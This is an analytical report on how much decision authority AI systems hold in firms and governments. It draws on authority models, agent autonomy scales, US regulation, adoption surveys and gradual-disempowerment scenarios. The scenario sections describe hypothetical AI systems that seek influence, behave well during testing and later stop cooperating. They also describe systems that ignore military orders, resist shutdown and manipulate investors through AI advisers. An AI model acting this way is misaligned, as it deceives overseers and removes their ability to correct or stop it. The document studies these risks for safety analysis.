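# How far language models are built into organizational work and decisions, 2024 to 2026

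## What it means for an AI system to make a decision in an organization

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products of this kind. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer), a database or a browser, to carry out a task in several steps. Between 2024 and 2026, companies and governments used both for letters, software, customer complaints, job interviews and reviews of public contracts. It is fairly well known how many people use these systems, but much less clear how much the systems decide. The extent of their decision-making matters for gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI systems replace human participation.

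Headlines about AI at work often conflate adoption, help and delegation. Adoption is the share of firms or people who use a tool for any purpose, so a firm counts even if its only use is one accountant having a chatbot polish an email. Help is a change in how fast or how well somebody works, as when a support worker edits a suggested reply and sends it. Delegation means leaving a choice to an AI system, and not only the work of carrying it out. A company where nearly everyone uses AI and saves a lot of time may still delegate hardly any choices to it. If an agent resets a company's prices every night, that company has delegated a good deal, even if nobody there uses a chatbot.

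The same software can advise in one office and in effect decide in another. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes an AI system that recommends how to divide work among staff. In one office, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the recommendations become the default assignments, and employees must justify any departure from them. Counting the system's users would not show this difference.

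Most research on AI in the workplace has not examined who holds decision authority. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplaces and found 14 with direct evidence on this question, compared with 87 on the psychological and social effects of the technology. Espinal Maya also notes that existing indices of "digital maturity" measure how much technology a firm has adopted rather than how well it fits the people who work there. The papers come from one part of the literature, so the count is only a rough guide to the rest.

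### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Different people could hold the two long before organizations used software. Shareholders formally control a company but have limited control over its board. Top executives may dominate the board, yet they often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

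Their explanation is based on information. In their model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out at most one of several projects that look alike at the start. (The paper calls them "principal" and "agent", but "agent" could be confused with the software term.) Each project brings the superior a profit and the subordinate a private benefit, such as easier work or better career prospects. Both put effort into finding out what the projects are worth, and the superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*.

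An informed superior picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate has proposed. An uninformed superior accepts the proposal, since a blind pick of her own could turn out much worse. So the subordinate's proposal prevails when the superior is uninformed and the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability

(1 − *E*)*e*.

In an invented example, a superior learns enough to judge only 5 percent of the matters on her desk (*E* = 0.05), and her subordinate learns enough to judge 90 percent (*e* = 0.9). Out of 1,000 matters, she makes an informed choice in 50. In 855, she signs the subordinate's proposal without knowing enough to judge it. In the other 95, neither knows enough, and nothing happens. She signs all 905 projects that go ahead but chose only about one in eighteen of them herself. If she learned enough to judge half of the matters, she would sign 450 proposals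 without that knowledge instead of 855.

She may sign even if she isn't lazy, because signing is the best she can do given what she knows. Aghion and Tirole trace low values of *E* to ordinary office conditions, above all too many subordinates per superior and too little time per decision. They also find that subordinates work harder to find good projects when they expect to be overruled less often, so a superior may gain by examining projects less.

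The result depends on assumptions, some of which matter a lot for AI. In the basic model, information is all or nothing, and the superior loses nothing by overruling the subordinate. Nobody can describe the projects in a contract beforehand, and the subordinate earns a flat wage and does not respond to bonuses. Most important, the two sides' interests overlap enough that the subordinate's favourite project benefits the superior on average. If a proposal might seriously harm her, she has no reason to approve it blindly. Aghion and Tirole point out that even an uninformed superior can then withhold approval until the subordinate shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project. A superior who understands little therefore keeps some control, provided she can demand evidence and check it.

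*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) rebuilds the model with an AI system that learns what the projects are worth without effort, alongside an employee for whom learning takes effort. The better the AI system, the less effort the employee puts into finding out, even when he keeps the final say. In the simplest version, suppose the project the AI system would choose is worth 80 percent as much to the employee as the one he would choose himself. When the system's chance of finding the answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the employee's chance of finding it himself falls from 0.60 to 0.28 if he has the final say, and from 0.50 to 0.10 if the AI system has it. These figures come from a formula, not from observing a workplace, but they do suggest that a person can keep formal authority for years while losing real authority.

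The analogy with a subordinate is awkward when it comes to private benefit, because a language model has no career to advance. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) traces the conflict of interest to the vendor, which trains certain values into the model. The firm that buys access can rewrite instructions and workflows but cannot undo that training. A system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can then gain real authority even if managers keep the sign-off, and Park argues that some of that authority belongs to the vendor. Park tested a freely downloadable model before and after this kind of training. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the scenario gave a legitimate business reason to do so. The scenarios were artificial and no manager acted on the advice, so the experiment is evidence about what the system can recommend but not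 about whether anyone would follow it.

### Five roles and one refund

The most useful scale for agents, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), has five levels, each corresponding to a different role for the user. The paper defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to work without the user's involvement. Autonomy in this sense is separate from capability, because developers can make a very capable agent stop and ask before every step. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this kind of scale back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment.

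Suppose a customer writes to a shop that her $180 coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a refund. A clerk handles the complaint with an AI agent.

If the clerk is an *operator*, he plans the work. He has the agent find the order and draft a reply, but he judges the claim and makes the payment himself. As a *collaborator*, he shares the planning and the work with the agent. The agent compares the customer's photographs with the delivery record while he phones the carrier, and he can edit its work or take it over at any time. If he is a *consultant*, the agent plans and handles most of the case. It sends him a question when his knowledge would help, such as whether the shop would rather offer a long-standing customer a replacement. He can request changes but may not be able to take over the work himself.

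As an *approver*, the clerk sees the proposal only after the agent has settled on a full refund, and he can accept or reject it. Feng and colleagues also have the approver supply passwords and step in when the agent gets stuck, but he does not help shape the proposal. As an *observer*, the clerk cannot accept or reject the refund. The agent pays the $180, and the clerk can read about it in the activity log. His only control is an emergency switch that stops the agent altogether.

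(The vocabulary can mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, also lists one in which "consultant" is the role of the AI system, which contributes only when a human calls on it. That is nearly the reverse of the user as consultant.)

When the clerk's role changes from operator to observer, the agent decides whether to pay instead of the clerk, though the model behind the agent may stay the same. Authority can also differ from one action to the next. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) uses "authority" for which decisions an agent may make and "autonomy" for how independently it carries them out. An agent that may only pay refunds of up to $50, but may do so unsupervised, has a lot of autonomy and very little authority.

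All of this describes what a system's design permits, but people may use the design badly. An approver who examines only one refund in twenty is close to being an observer for the other nineteen. Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals among the unsolved problems of their fourth level. Another is that an agent may not recognize which of its actions are serious enough to need consent. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) warns that approval can become a formality, and that the human may then take the blame for outcomes they could not meaningfully control. According to the same paper, showing the approver an explanation or a confidence score next to each proposal has not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI systems.

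### Which decisions count

A consequential decision is a choice that is hard to reverse and that commits money, changes a person's job, benefits or rights, or alters a system others depend on. Dismissing a clerk would qualify. A single $180 refund hardly would, but a rule that refuses refunds to customers who don't provide a photograph might if it applies to a hundred thousand people.

Legislators have defined decisions more narrowly. The Colorado General Assembly's summary *Automated Decision-Making Technology* describes a consequential decision under the state's new law as one that concerns an individual's access to, eligibility for or compensation in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. Deleting a company's database would not qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on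 Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law on May 14, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

Colorado's rules apply where a tool "materially influences" such a decision. California's privacy regulator sets a higher threshold, requiring that the technology replace or substantially replace human decision-making. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, the California rules do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other information, and has the authority to change the decision. Only the last condition concerns formal authority, and the first two come close to requiring a high *E*. A manager who signs everything unread should therefore not count as human involvement, though a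 regulator would have to find out that she doesn't read what she signs.

To place any particular use of an AI system, one needs answers to four questions:

1. Who sets the goal?
2. Who picks the option?
3. Who can stop or reverse the choice, and does so in practice?
4. What is at stake?

With the clerk as approver, the shop's management sets the goal through its refund policy, the agent picks the option, the clerk can stop the payment, and $180 is at stake. A description of the software can't establish whether he ever does stop one. Reversing a decision afterwards deserves as much attention as approving it beforehand. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the subordinate goes ahead without approval and the superior can halt the project later at some expense. She will do so only when the expected loss exceeds that expense, so smaller errors stand. Many businesses that let an agent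 act first and review its work later have chosen this arrangement, perhaps without realizing it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys measure adoption well and can establish who has the right to sign, but they measure real authority less well. Aghion and Tirole suggest questionnaires as one measure of it, but the superior with 905 signatures might honestly report that she makes the decisions.

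Usage logs record what an agent proposed and what the person accepted, edited or interrupted, but they seldom record whether anyone read the proposal. Suppose two approvers each have 1,000 refunds to check. The first studies 50, rejects 10 of those, and approves the rest without studying them. The second studies all 1,000 and also rejects 10. Both have the same high approval rate, a common statistic for coding tools, although the first has almost no real authority and the second has a great deal. Aghion and Tirole also caution that counting how often superiors overrule subordinates can mislead, because subordinates do not make proposals they know will fail. Similarly, an operator's instructions may have removed an option before the agent could propose it, leaving nothing to log.

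A randomized field experiment is a trial in real jobs in which chance decides who gets the tool. It usually measures the effect of access, which is the average difference between everyone offered the tool and everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. If 500 clerks out of 1,000 get an assistant, and 300 of them save ten minutes a day each by using it while 200 ignore it, the effect of access is six minutes a day. Comparing users with non-users would be a mistake, because clerks who take up new tools may well have been quicker to begin with. However, the six-minute average understates what the tool does for the people who use it.

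Such a trial supports strong claims about cause, but only for the outcome it measured. Nobody can tell from the minutes saved who granted the refunds. To learn about authority, an experimenter has to measure the decisions themselves. She could show the agent's recommendation to a random half of the clerks and see whether they grant more refunds than the other half. Or she could add a hundred proposals that she knows are wrong to each approver's queue. An approver who studies 5 percent of proposals would catch about five of them, while one who studies every proposal would catch nearly all.

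## What stories of gradual loss of control assume about who decides

Some researchers expect an AI catastrophe to unfold more slowly than in the familiar story, where a machine seizes power within days. They expect companies and governments to hand tasks over to machines one after another, because the machines do them better or more cheaply, until nobody can take the tasks back. Three texts describe this process in detail: one by Paul Christiano from 2019, one by Andrew Critch from 2021, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors. The outcomes are similar, but the texts give different causes for the handover, so different facts about present-day workplaces are relevant to each.

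### Christiano: goals that are easy to measure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, distinguishes goals that are easy to measure over a short period, such as reducing reported crime, from goals that are not, such as reducing actual crime. Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps the ones that score well, so it can help a police force reduce complaints much more easily than it can help make people safer.

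Christiano expects this gap to widen until measurable targets steer most institutions. In his scenario, companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and law enforcement creates a feeling of security, partly by hiding its own failures. People keep their positions and property. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, and some try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

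For a while, people notice when a target has gone wrong and replace it. Later the systems become too complicated for people to reason about, and people hand the repair work to machines that also pursue some measurable target. There may never be a day when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people are getting richer and the trouble looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

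The second half of the essay adds AI systems that seek influence. Training might produce them by accident, since a system that seeks influence has good reason to behave well during testing, though Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen. Such systems make themselves useful at first, then stop cooperating once society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack. There may also be no visible disaster. Military leaders might issue an order one day and find that the automated forces ignore it.

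In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described two obstacles to rolling all this back. He imagined that humanity had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to remove them. Only the second obstacle requires AI systems that pursue something their owners did not want. An organization can become dependent on software that has no aims at all, and a payroll department that has dismissed its clerks already has a small version of that problem. Christiano offers both halves of the essay as a picture of what happens if researchers fail to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what people intend.

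### Critch: the production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which the handover of control begins with office software. Technology companies sell a "management assistant" that analyses a firm's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can manage their staff directly. Firms that hold back become less competitive, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes including chief executives. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction and utilities, increasingly trade with one another. One of them develops a version that does engineering and can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

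In this story, the companies keep their boards, but the members are worried and overwhelmed and can't tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Each company's goal is roughly to maximize production, but its actual objectives lie in parameters that early training happened to produce and that nobody can interpret. Goods are so cheap that a court would struggle to find any harm to consumers. By the time people are certain that something is wrong, the companies have well-defended facilities and supply everyone's basic needs. They eventually use up resources that humans need but machines don't, such as drinking water.

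Critch then changes the details. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. Some people ask their governments to shut the system down, but no government can do that without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

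All the versions end the same way, and Critch calls the process they share a robust agent-agnostic process, where "agent" means anyone or anything that acts. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process going. If he is right, the order in which jobs disappear is of little use for predicting the outcome. A company that hands its programming to AI systems but leaves management to people might be in the version where engineering is automated first.

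Critch also describes a war that starts by mistake. Two countries deter each other with automated systems for detecting attacks. In the first version, the systems retaliate on their own. In the second, human teams watch the output and have public instructions to retaliate if it shows an attack. In both versions, a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. The teams have the formal authority to launch, but their information comes from the faulty system and their instructions leave them no discretion.

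### Kulveit and co-authors: institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and co-authors describe a gradual loss of control that requires neither a sudden jump in capability nor AI systems that conspire to gain power. They first ask why companies, states and the producers of culture now serve people as well as they do. Part of their answer is that people steer these institutions on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other part is that the institutions cannot function without people, since companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and publishers and broadcasters need audiences. Workers can quit and soldiers can refuse to fire, which gives people bargaining power that does not come from a constitution.

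The next step is substitution, in which AI systems become more competitive than humans in almost every role, including making decisions, creating art and keeping people company. Suppose a government raises 60 of every 100 dollars of revenue from taxes on wages. It then has a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. Now suppose machines do most of the work, and taxes on wages bring in only 5 of every 100 dollars, while taxes on automated firms bring in the rest. A finance minister who closes schools would lose almost no revenue, so the financial reason to keep them open is mostly gone, although voters may still insist on schools and the minister may believe in them.

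Competition makes it hard for anyone to hold back from replacing people with AI. A manager who keeps human staff out of loyalty pays more than her rivals and may lose business to them. A general who insists on human judgement may lose to an army that reacts faster. Switching to AI may be a sensible choice for each of them, given what others are doing, even if neither wants a world without human influence.

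The last step connects the domains. People who lose out in one part of society usually fight back through another, as when workers who lose their jobs vote for a government that promises to protect them. That works only if the state still has to respond to them. Kulveit and co-authors argue that each loss makes the next one harder to repair. In their account, firms that have little need for workers use their wealth to influence politics, politicians write the rules for those firms, and AI-generated culture shapes what voters want from both.

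By the end of these stories, AI systems do most of the work, make most of the economic decisions and produce much of the culture. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes the state at this stage as an effective bureaucracy that AI governs without mechanisms for democratic participation. Most people have lost their economic roles. They may still have a vote, but politicians no longer need them. People cannot regain control because their means of doing so depended on being needed.

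It is unclear how much being needed protects people. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, which suggests that votes and laws can protect people whose labour the economy does not use. Kulveit and co-authors could reply that pensioners are protected because most adults still work and expect to grow old themselves. Both explanations fit the facts, and today's economies can't settle which is right because they all still need most of their people.

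### The level of authority and its direction

In all three stories, AI systems gain high authority near the end. Christiano's influence-seekers begin with useful services and reasonable policy advice, and Critch's management assistant begins with recommendations. An observer in the early years of any of these stories would therefore see AI systems with many users and little authority, just as she would in a world where AI systems permanently remain tools.

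Finding that AI systems have little authority in 2026 would be only weak evidence against stories of gradual loss of control, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader gives the stories an even chance of coming true. She thinks the probability that AI systems would have little authority in 2026 is 95 percent if the stories are true and 99 percent if they are false. If she then finds that they do have little authority, her estimate should fall from 50 percent to 49. High use in 2026 would likewise be weak evidence for the stories if she expects it about equally whether or not they are true.

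She can learn more from the direction of change. Suppose she thinks a steady five-year rise in important decisions that no person examines has a 60 percent chance of happening if the stories are true and a 20 percent chance if they are false. If she sees such a rise, her estimate that they are true should go from 50 percent to 75. But she has to measure the same kind of decision each time. If a shop lets an agent pay 5 percent of refunds unreviewed one year and 40 percent the next, its managers may still make every decision about staff and prices. The authority given to agents could also rise from low to moderate and stay there permanently.

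The stories differ in how much time there would be to watch a trend. In the fastest version of Critch's production web, programmers have set up five automated trading organizations by day 30, and by day 150 such organizations have deals with almost every major company. Annual measurements would miss the whole change. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that warns them about a large one. A clean record is reassuring about the systems people have already used, but much less so about a later stage when those systems have more to gain from misbehaving.

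This story of gradual loss of control fits almost any observation from the early years, so it is nearly useless as a forecast for that period. But it also makes claims about later stages, which people can dispute now.

### Would obedient AI systems protect their owners?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could concentrate power, finds little argument that business executives, officials and owners of capital would lose power as long as their AI systems do what they want. The leaders of the United States and China, and of the top AI companies, would have the best systems in the world working for them. He does agree that power could pass from other citizens to this fairly small group, because a state has less reason to look after its citizens once their labour has no economic value.

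David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, disagrees. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he argued that humans could lose control even if AI systems faithfully follow the goals of the people who operate them. For example, a company's board might appoint an obedient AI chief executive and review its plans every month. When a rival's board drops its monthly reviews and starts closing deals faster, the first board moves to quarterly reviews, then to annual ones. The AI system warns the directors that it will make more choices they would not have made, and they tell it to go ahead because they would otherwise lose the market. The board now decides very little, even though the AI system has obeyed every instruction.

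The directors would all be better off if every board kept its monthly reviews, so the disagreement is about whether they could agree to do that. Obedient AI systems might be good at negotiating such deals and checking that everyone keeps to them, which would strengthen Davidson's objection. But competition law might forbid a deal between companies, and there is no higher authority to enforce one between states.

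A related disagreement is about ordinary people, who might each have a loyal AI representative that controlled their assets and looked after their interests. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) found it hard to tell whether Kulveit and co-authors doubt that everyone would get such a representative, or doubt that it would be enough. The first doubt is about who can afford AI systems and who controls them. The second is the same problem the board has, but for a whole population instead of a few companies.

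Davidson seems right that the argument that most people will lose influence is much stronger than the argument that everyone will. So it matters whose goals an AI system follows. If a president uses AI systems to run every ministry exactly as he wishes, his citizens have lost their influence, but a human still sets the goals.

### Shares and votes

People would also still own property. If AI systems run a company, its shareholders can collect dividends, replace the board or sell their shares. Citizens can vote for a party that promises to tax the AI systems. On this view, AI systems are like any other capital, and it does not matter that their owners understand little of what the systems do.

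Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) argues against relying on ownership and compares owners of capital to the aristocracy. During the industrial revolution, British landowners kept their estates and titles, while much of the new wealth, and eventually much of the political power, went to people who ran things the landowners did not. One commenter replied that aristocrats were individuals with no shared interest in preserving their class's position. This suggests that some aristocrats may have gained from the change, but also that a class of owners may not defend its power even when it has time to.

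The analogy is limited because the people who displaced the landowners had their own claims to property and votes, while an AI system has none unless people grant it one. Christiano's example of manipulated investors is a better reply. These investors keep their property rights but rely on AI advisers to learn what their money has done, so they receive an income without making any decisions that matter.

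Whether owners end up there depends on whether they can check what they approve. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who knows little can still refuse to sign until she sees evidence she can verify. Shareholders have long relied on auditors to do this checking, without understanding the business themselves. The reply therefore holds only if AI systems also come to do the auditing, or if the auditors can't follow what they audit.

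*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a future in which elections continue and representatives ratify AI recommendations they cannot understand. The paper is speculative, and its simulation explores the consequences of its assumptions rather than measuring any real government. But a parliament could clearly lose influence while keeping all its formal powers if its members can't judge the proposals they vote on.

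### Can institutions take power back?

Jedlička thinks stories of gradual loss of control leave out how society responds. He mainly criticizes Kulveit and co-authors and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. He objects that these stories include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that their societies slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In practice, he argues, people interpret what is happening to them and organize against it, and their opponents organize too. He cites the military historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through.

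Expectations alone can change the outcome. A sound bank can fail if depositors believe it will and withdraw their money. Fear of AI systems might produce strikes, bans or political upheaval long before any system has much authority. Jedlička calls such upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks some of the worst disruption may come from the expectation of advanced AI.

This is a good objection to any confident prediction of a smooth decline, but a weaker argument that humans would keep control. Christiano and Critch do include opposition, but in their accounts it fails. Populist movements are poorly directed, states that brake fall behind the others, and the shutdown some citizens ask for would take a civil war. Critch also cites research on industries where competition has raised standards, so he does not treat a race to the bottom as inevitable. Jedlička's own list of social mechanisms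 includes lock-in and emotional attachment, which could make people less willing to give up AI systems.

Another reply, suggested by Kulveit and co-authors' mechanism, is that people will have far more leverage to resist while institutions still depend on them. A strike hurts an employer who needs workers, but in an economy that runs without them, a general strike would inconvenience only the strikers. Evidence that a company or ministry has taken power back from an AI system today is encouraging, but it comes from the period when taking it back is easiest.

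Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, would say that delegation alone does not show that an institution has been disempowered, even if it fails to take the decision back. People often delegate while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who has authority. In this account, permanent disempowerment begins when they lose both that ability and any realistic means of getting it back.

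The authors use two quantities that are easy to confuse. *H*, between 0 and 1, stands for how much effective influence people have at a given time. *Q* is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of influence, given that some hazardous process is under way:

*Q* = 1 − P(permanent loss | hazardous process).

A low *H* means people are in a bad situation they might still get out of, while a low *Q* means a high risk of never getting out, even if people still decide most things today. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no calibrated scale for *H* and estimate neither quantity. The distinction is useful mainly because evidence about workplaces usually concerns something like *H*, while the catastrophe in the stories is a permanent loss of control.

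A hypothetical city benefits office replaces 200 caseworkers with an AI system. Five years later, only 20 people there know the rules well enough to decide a case. The contract lets the city cancel at any time, but canceling would stop payments for months, so the city has lost much of its practical ability to reverse the decision. It could recover that ability by training new caseworkers over two or three years and running both systems side by side in the meantime.

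For the loss to become permanent, something also has to prevent retraining. Sahoo suggests that money would, because rebuilding human expertise has to compete for funds with AI systems that give faster results, and each year without experts leaves fewer people who could teach new ones. That explains why a city might choose not to retrain people, but not why it would be unable to, even in an emergency with the public demanding it. For that, the stories have to assume either that most of society loses the skills at once, so that no other city, company or country has them, or that AI systems or their beneficiaries resist.

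The claim that the loss of control is permanent therefore needs the most evidence, and it is also the hardest to support by observation. Ten years without recovery would not prove that recovery is impossible, but a single recovery would show that the process was reversible at that place and time.

### What the stories require

In these stories, humanity loses control only if all the conditions below occur at the same time and last. Any one of them can occur alone without that result. For example, an automated stock-trading desk makes high-stakes choices, but its owners can switch it off. The last condition comes mainly from Critch and from Kulveit and co-authors. In Christiano's story, by contrast, manipulated investors could lose their influence even if the economy still employed many people.

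| Condition | What an observer would see if it held | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth across functions | AI systems make most of the main decisions in business, finance, government, policing and the media, in several large countries | Heavy reliance on AI systems in one occupation or industry |
| Delegated choice of goals | AI systems choose what organizations pursue, or the people who set the goals can't tell whether the systems follow them | AI systems choose the means to a goal that people set and can check |
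| High stakes | AI systems' choices commit large sums, change people's rights or livelihoods, or direct the use of force | Many small choices that people can cheaply correct |
| Loss of practical reversal | Attempts to withdraw AI systems fail, and people no longer have the skills, money or power to rebuild an alternative | A slow or expensive withdrawal that succeeds |
| Human participation no longer needed | Production, tax revenue and public order hold up when people withdraw their labour and cooperation | Job losses in an economy that still depends on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers |

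## What surveys of firms and workers show about use

In all the stories above, AI systems end up at work in most parts of the economy. Surveys are one of the few kinds of evidence that can cover a whole economy, but their results differ widely. In November 2025, about 17 percent of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI, while a survey of US executives that month produced a figure of 78 percent.

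### Two surveys, sixty points apart

The lower figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Census Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a pool of 1.2 million, so each business gets it once every twelve weeks, as the programmer Simon Willison explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The survey asks whether the business used AI in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions". The share answering yes rose steadily from 17.3 percent in the first half of November 2025 to 21.8 percent in late July 2026 and 24.6 percent in the two weeks to October 4, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied. That is a little faster than businesses predicted. In surveys from December to May, between 20 and 23 percent expected to be using AI within six months, according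 to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

The higher figure comes from a four-country survey. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to almost 6,000 people, mostly chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers, between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69 percent of businesses used AI: 78 percent in the United States, 71 in the United Kingdom, 65 in Germany and 59 in Australia. In a March revision, they note that estimates from recent studies differ by more than a factor of ten.

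Question wording accounts for some of this. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI "in producing goods or services". A factory that makes door handles and has a chatbot write its job advertisements could truthfully answer no to that question and yes to the broader one that replaced it. In the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), the old series ends at about 10 percent and the new one starts at about 18. Of the five industries compared in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), manufacturing had the largest relative increase in reported use, at 159 percent, though actual use in factories can have changed little in those few weeks.

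Estimates of adoption also depend on what counts as AI. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list that included text generation, visual content, data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and counted a firm as a user if the executive ticked any item. A firm that used robots but no language models therefore counts toward the 69 percent. Only 41 percent of the firms used language models to generate text, which is the better measure of language model use.

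The share of firms that use AI can differ widely from the share of employees who work for those firms. If one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each don't, 10 percent of the firms use AI, but 91 percent of the employees work for a firm that does, even if only 50 of them ever use the tool. Allen reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of US firms and employ 56 percent of the workers. Large firms also use AI more. Willison calculates that in the six Census surveys up to early October 2026, an average of 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, compared with 23.3 percent of firms with one to four employees.

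The Census Bureau's headline figure of 18 percent counts firms. The American figure of 78 percent is weighted by employment, as Allen points out, so it is closer to the share of workers whose employer uses AI. Allen thinks differences in the mix of large and small firms probably explain a considerable part of the gap. But when Census economists weighted the bureau's survey answers by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the share rose only to 32 percent. On that evidence, weighting closes 14 points of the 60-point gap (author's arithmetic).

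The broad list of technologies can't explain all of the remaining 46 points either. When Allen counts only language models, the executives' figure is still 54 percent, well above the Census Bureau's 32 percent for AI of any kind. The rest must come largely from who answers and how they understand the question. Yotzov and colleagues say the people who fill in the Census form are typically not executives and may not know what their firm uses. About one in ten tick "do not know". Allen suggests that they may also think the Bureau is asking only about substantial uses, and that senior leaders may feel some pressure to report that their company is keeping up. Separating these explanations would require putting both questions to the same firms.

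The name used for the technology may affect survey answers. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and from October 19 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining in brackets that this was formerly AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, while yes answers slipped from 24.6 to 24.2 percent. Nobody has established that the new name was the cause. The Bureau also changed its examples, which now include generating marketing material and writing code, and these could have reminded some owners of uses they had forgotten. Among businesses that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent (author's arithmetic). In the next survey, yes answers made up 25.0 percent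 of the total. The series is still usable, but a difference of about one point between surveys before and after the wording change means very little.

Surveys of small businesses differ even more. Texas Border Business's *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) cites a US Chamber of Commerce figure that 66 percent of them use AI. In a survey by PYMNTS, a payments news outlet, the share depends on how much use is counted. *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 88 percent of small businesses have used AI, 74 percent use it at least occasionally, and 44 percent use it frequently.

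The Census Bureau's figure is the best guide to how many US businesses use AI because its sample resembles the population of businesses, though only about one in ten businesses it contacts respond. The figure from the survey of executives is a better guide to how many people work somewhere that uses AI. Neither figure is a good guide to how much of the work AI does.

### What the firms do with it

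The Census Bureau added more detailed questions from November 2025 to February 2026. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report that, among businesses that use AI, 52 percent use it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in information technology. Fifty-seven percent of businesses that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions.

The figure for strategy could cover both help with writing and help with deciding what a company pursues. An owner could reasonably tick "strategy and business development" after having a chatbot tidy up a pitch to investors, or after asking it which market to enter and doing what it recommends. The same businesses listed the tasks for which their workers use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. Writing or editing came first, at 85 percent, followed by looking up information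 or technical help at 50 percent and analysing documents at 47 percent.

Bonney and colleagues also asked whether AI helps people with existing tasks, replaces tasks or creates new ones. Two thirds of the businesses said it only helps, and of those that had replaced any tasks, 71 percent had replaced a small number. This question is the closest the Bureau comes to asking about delegation. The answers suggest that people still take part in most of the work, but they don't establish that people make the decisions, since a firm would probably also say that AI helps a manager who approves proposals she can't judge.

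The effects on firms have been small so far. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90 percent of executives said AI had not changed employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89 percent reported no effect on productivity, defined as sales volume per employee. The average reported gain in productivity was about 0.29 percent. These are executives' own estimates, and a small effect is easy to miss because sales also depend on other factors, such as interest rates.

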